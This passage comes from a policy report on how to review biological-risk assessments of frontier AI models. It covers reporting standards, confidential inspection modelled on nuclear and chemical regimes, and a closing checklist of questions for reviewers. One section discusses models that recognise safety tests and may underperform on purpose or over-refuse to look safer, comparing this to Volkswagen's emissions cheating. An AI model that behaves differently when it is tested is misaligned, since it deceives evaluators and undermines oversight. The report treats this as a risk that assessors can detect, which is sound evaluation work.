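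These reports are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already unusually open. The criteria remain useful for newer reports. SecureBio, for instance, reports that for its tests of GPT-5.5 it had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter turned off. Readers can therefore tell that the scores describe the model without that safeguard and that the testers had about a week.

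Better reporting would solve only part of the problem of comparing assessments. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that a model's score can depend on how much reasoning the tester allows, and that companies don't always report this setting. But even fully reported tests may measure different things. If one company tests recall of facts and another tests experiment planning, a score of 80 percent on both doesn't make their models equally risky. There is also no agreed way to judge safeguards, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. This matters a great deal for a model like Mythos 5, whose "low" rating depends on its safeguards.

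### Secrecy and inspection

Companies keep some test questions secret to prevent misuse, and because published questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check the questions.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave sensitive details out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. This would resolve much of the conflict, since most of the STREAM criteria concern methods that are of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a test had 33 questions, or that two graders agreed on 80 percent of the answers, doesn't make anyone more dangerous. A company can also explain what evidence would change its conclusion without revealing any biology. Reviewers should therefore accept secrecy as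 a reason to withhold a question, but rarely as a reason to withhold the number of questions, the baseline or the margin of error.

Nuclear and chemical agencies have dealt with the same conflict for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps power plants' detailed security plans from the public, but its inspectors read them. It also has a trained team stage a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years, and it publishes a general account of the results. The mock attacks let the commission test defences against sabotage, which its numerical safety goals don't cover, without estimating how likely a real attack is.

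IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The agency keeps facility details confidential and publishes its overall conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and in some inspections a government can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, as long as it addresses the inspectors' concerns another way.

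Classified review can work for biology too. A review committee was able to find the wrong formula in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment because it had access to material the public did not. However, reviewers with clearances are a small group and may share the assumptions of the people they are checking.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors get access through a law or treaty, but an outside AI tester often depends on the developer's permission, and the developer may decide which version to provide and for how long. A statement that an independent body "reviewed" the results could mean that it reran the tests or that it read a summary. However, AI testers can repeat a benchmark on the same model cheaply and safely, whereas an inspector can't rerun a reactor accident. Governments could therefore have an independent body rerun a random selection of a company's tests, including the secret ones, and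 publish only how closely the scores matched.

### Models that recognise a test

A pump or a canister of chlorine behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. But AI models now often suspect that they are being tested, and OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data can reveal the test, and a model that detects it may give the answers it predicts evaluators want. Evaluators also have to consider the wider decline in oversight described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

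A model that suspects it is being tested could distort a biological assessment. It could deliberately answer badly, which would make it appear less capable than it is, or refuse more requests than usual, which would make its safeguards appear stronger than they are. Suspicion alone does not prove that the model has done either. Assessors can look for the effect by giving the model the same task in a realistic setting and in an obviously artificial one, and comparing the scores.

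The closest precedent is Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as an example of misleading safety evidence. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised laboratory conditions and reduced emissions during the test. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Assessors should still use a similar check and compare the model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use.

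### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask these questions about any assessment, whether it comes from a company or a government.

| Question | Why ask it |
|---|---|
| What result would make you withdraw this conclusion? | None of the three company reports from 2025 specified one. |
| Which of your estimates has anyone compared with a real outcome? | Forecasters could check their predictions about a laboratory trial, but not about an epidemic. |
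| How far apart were the individual experts? | A median of 0.3 percent concealed a 200-fold range among the middle half. |
| What is the risk in absolute terms? | The 2006 ranking gave only each agent's share of the total. |
| What happens to the estimate if the attacker changes plans? | The 2006 event tree kept the attacker's choices fixed when defences changed. |
| Which version of the model and the test did you use, and with what settings? | An easier test hid the difference between o1 and o3. |
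| What are you comparing the model with? | Ten small increases, each measured against the previous model, can add up to a large one. |
| Did you change a definition shortly before reaching the verdict? | Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold two weeks before publishing a close decision. |
| Does the rating assume that the safeguards work, and who tested them? | Anthropic's "low" rating depended on safeguards that companies have no agreed way to evaluate. |
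| Who outside the organisation saw the secret details, and could they rerun the tests? | Reviewers with access to the 2006 assessment found a wrong formula. |
| Did the model appear to recognise the test? | A high refusal rate or a low score may not reflect its behaviour with real users. |
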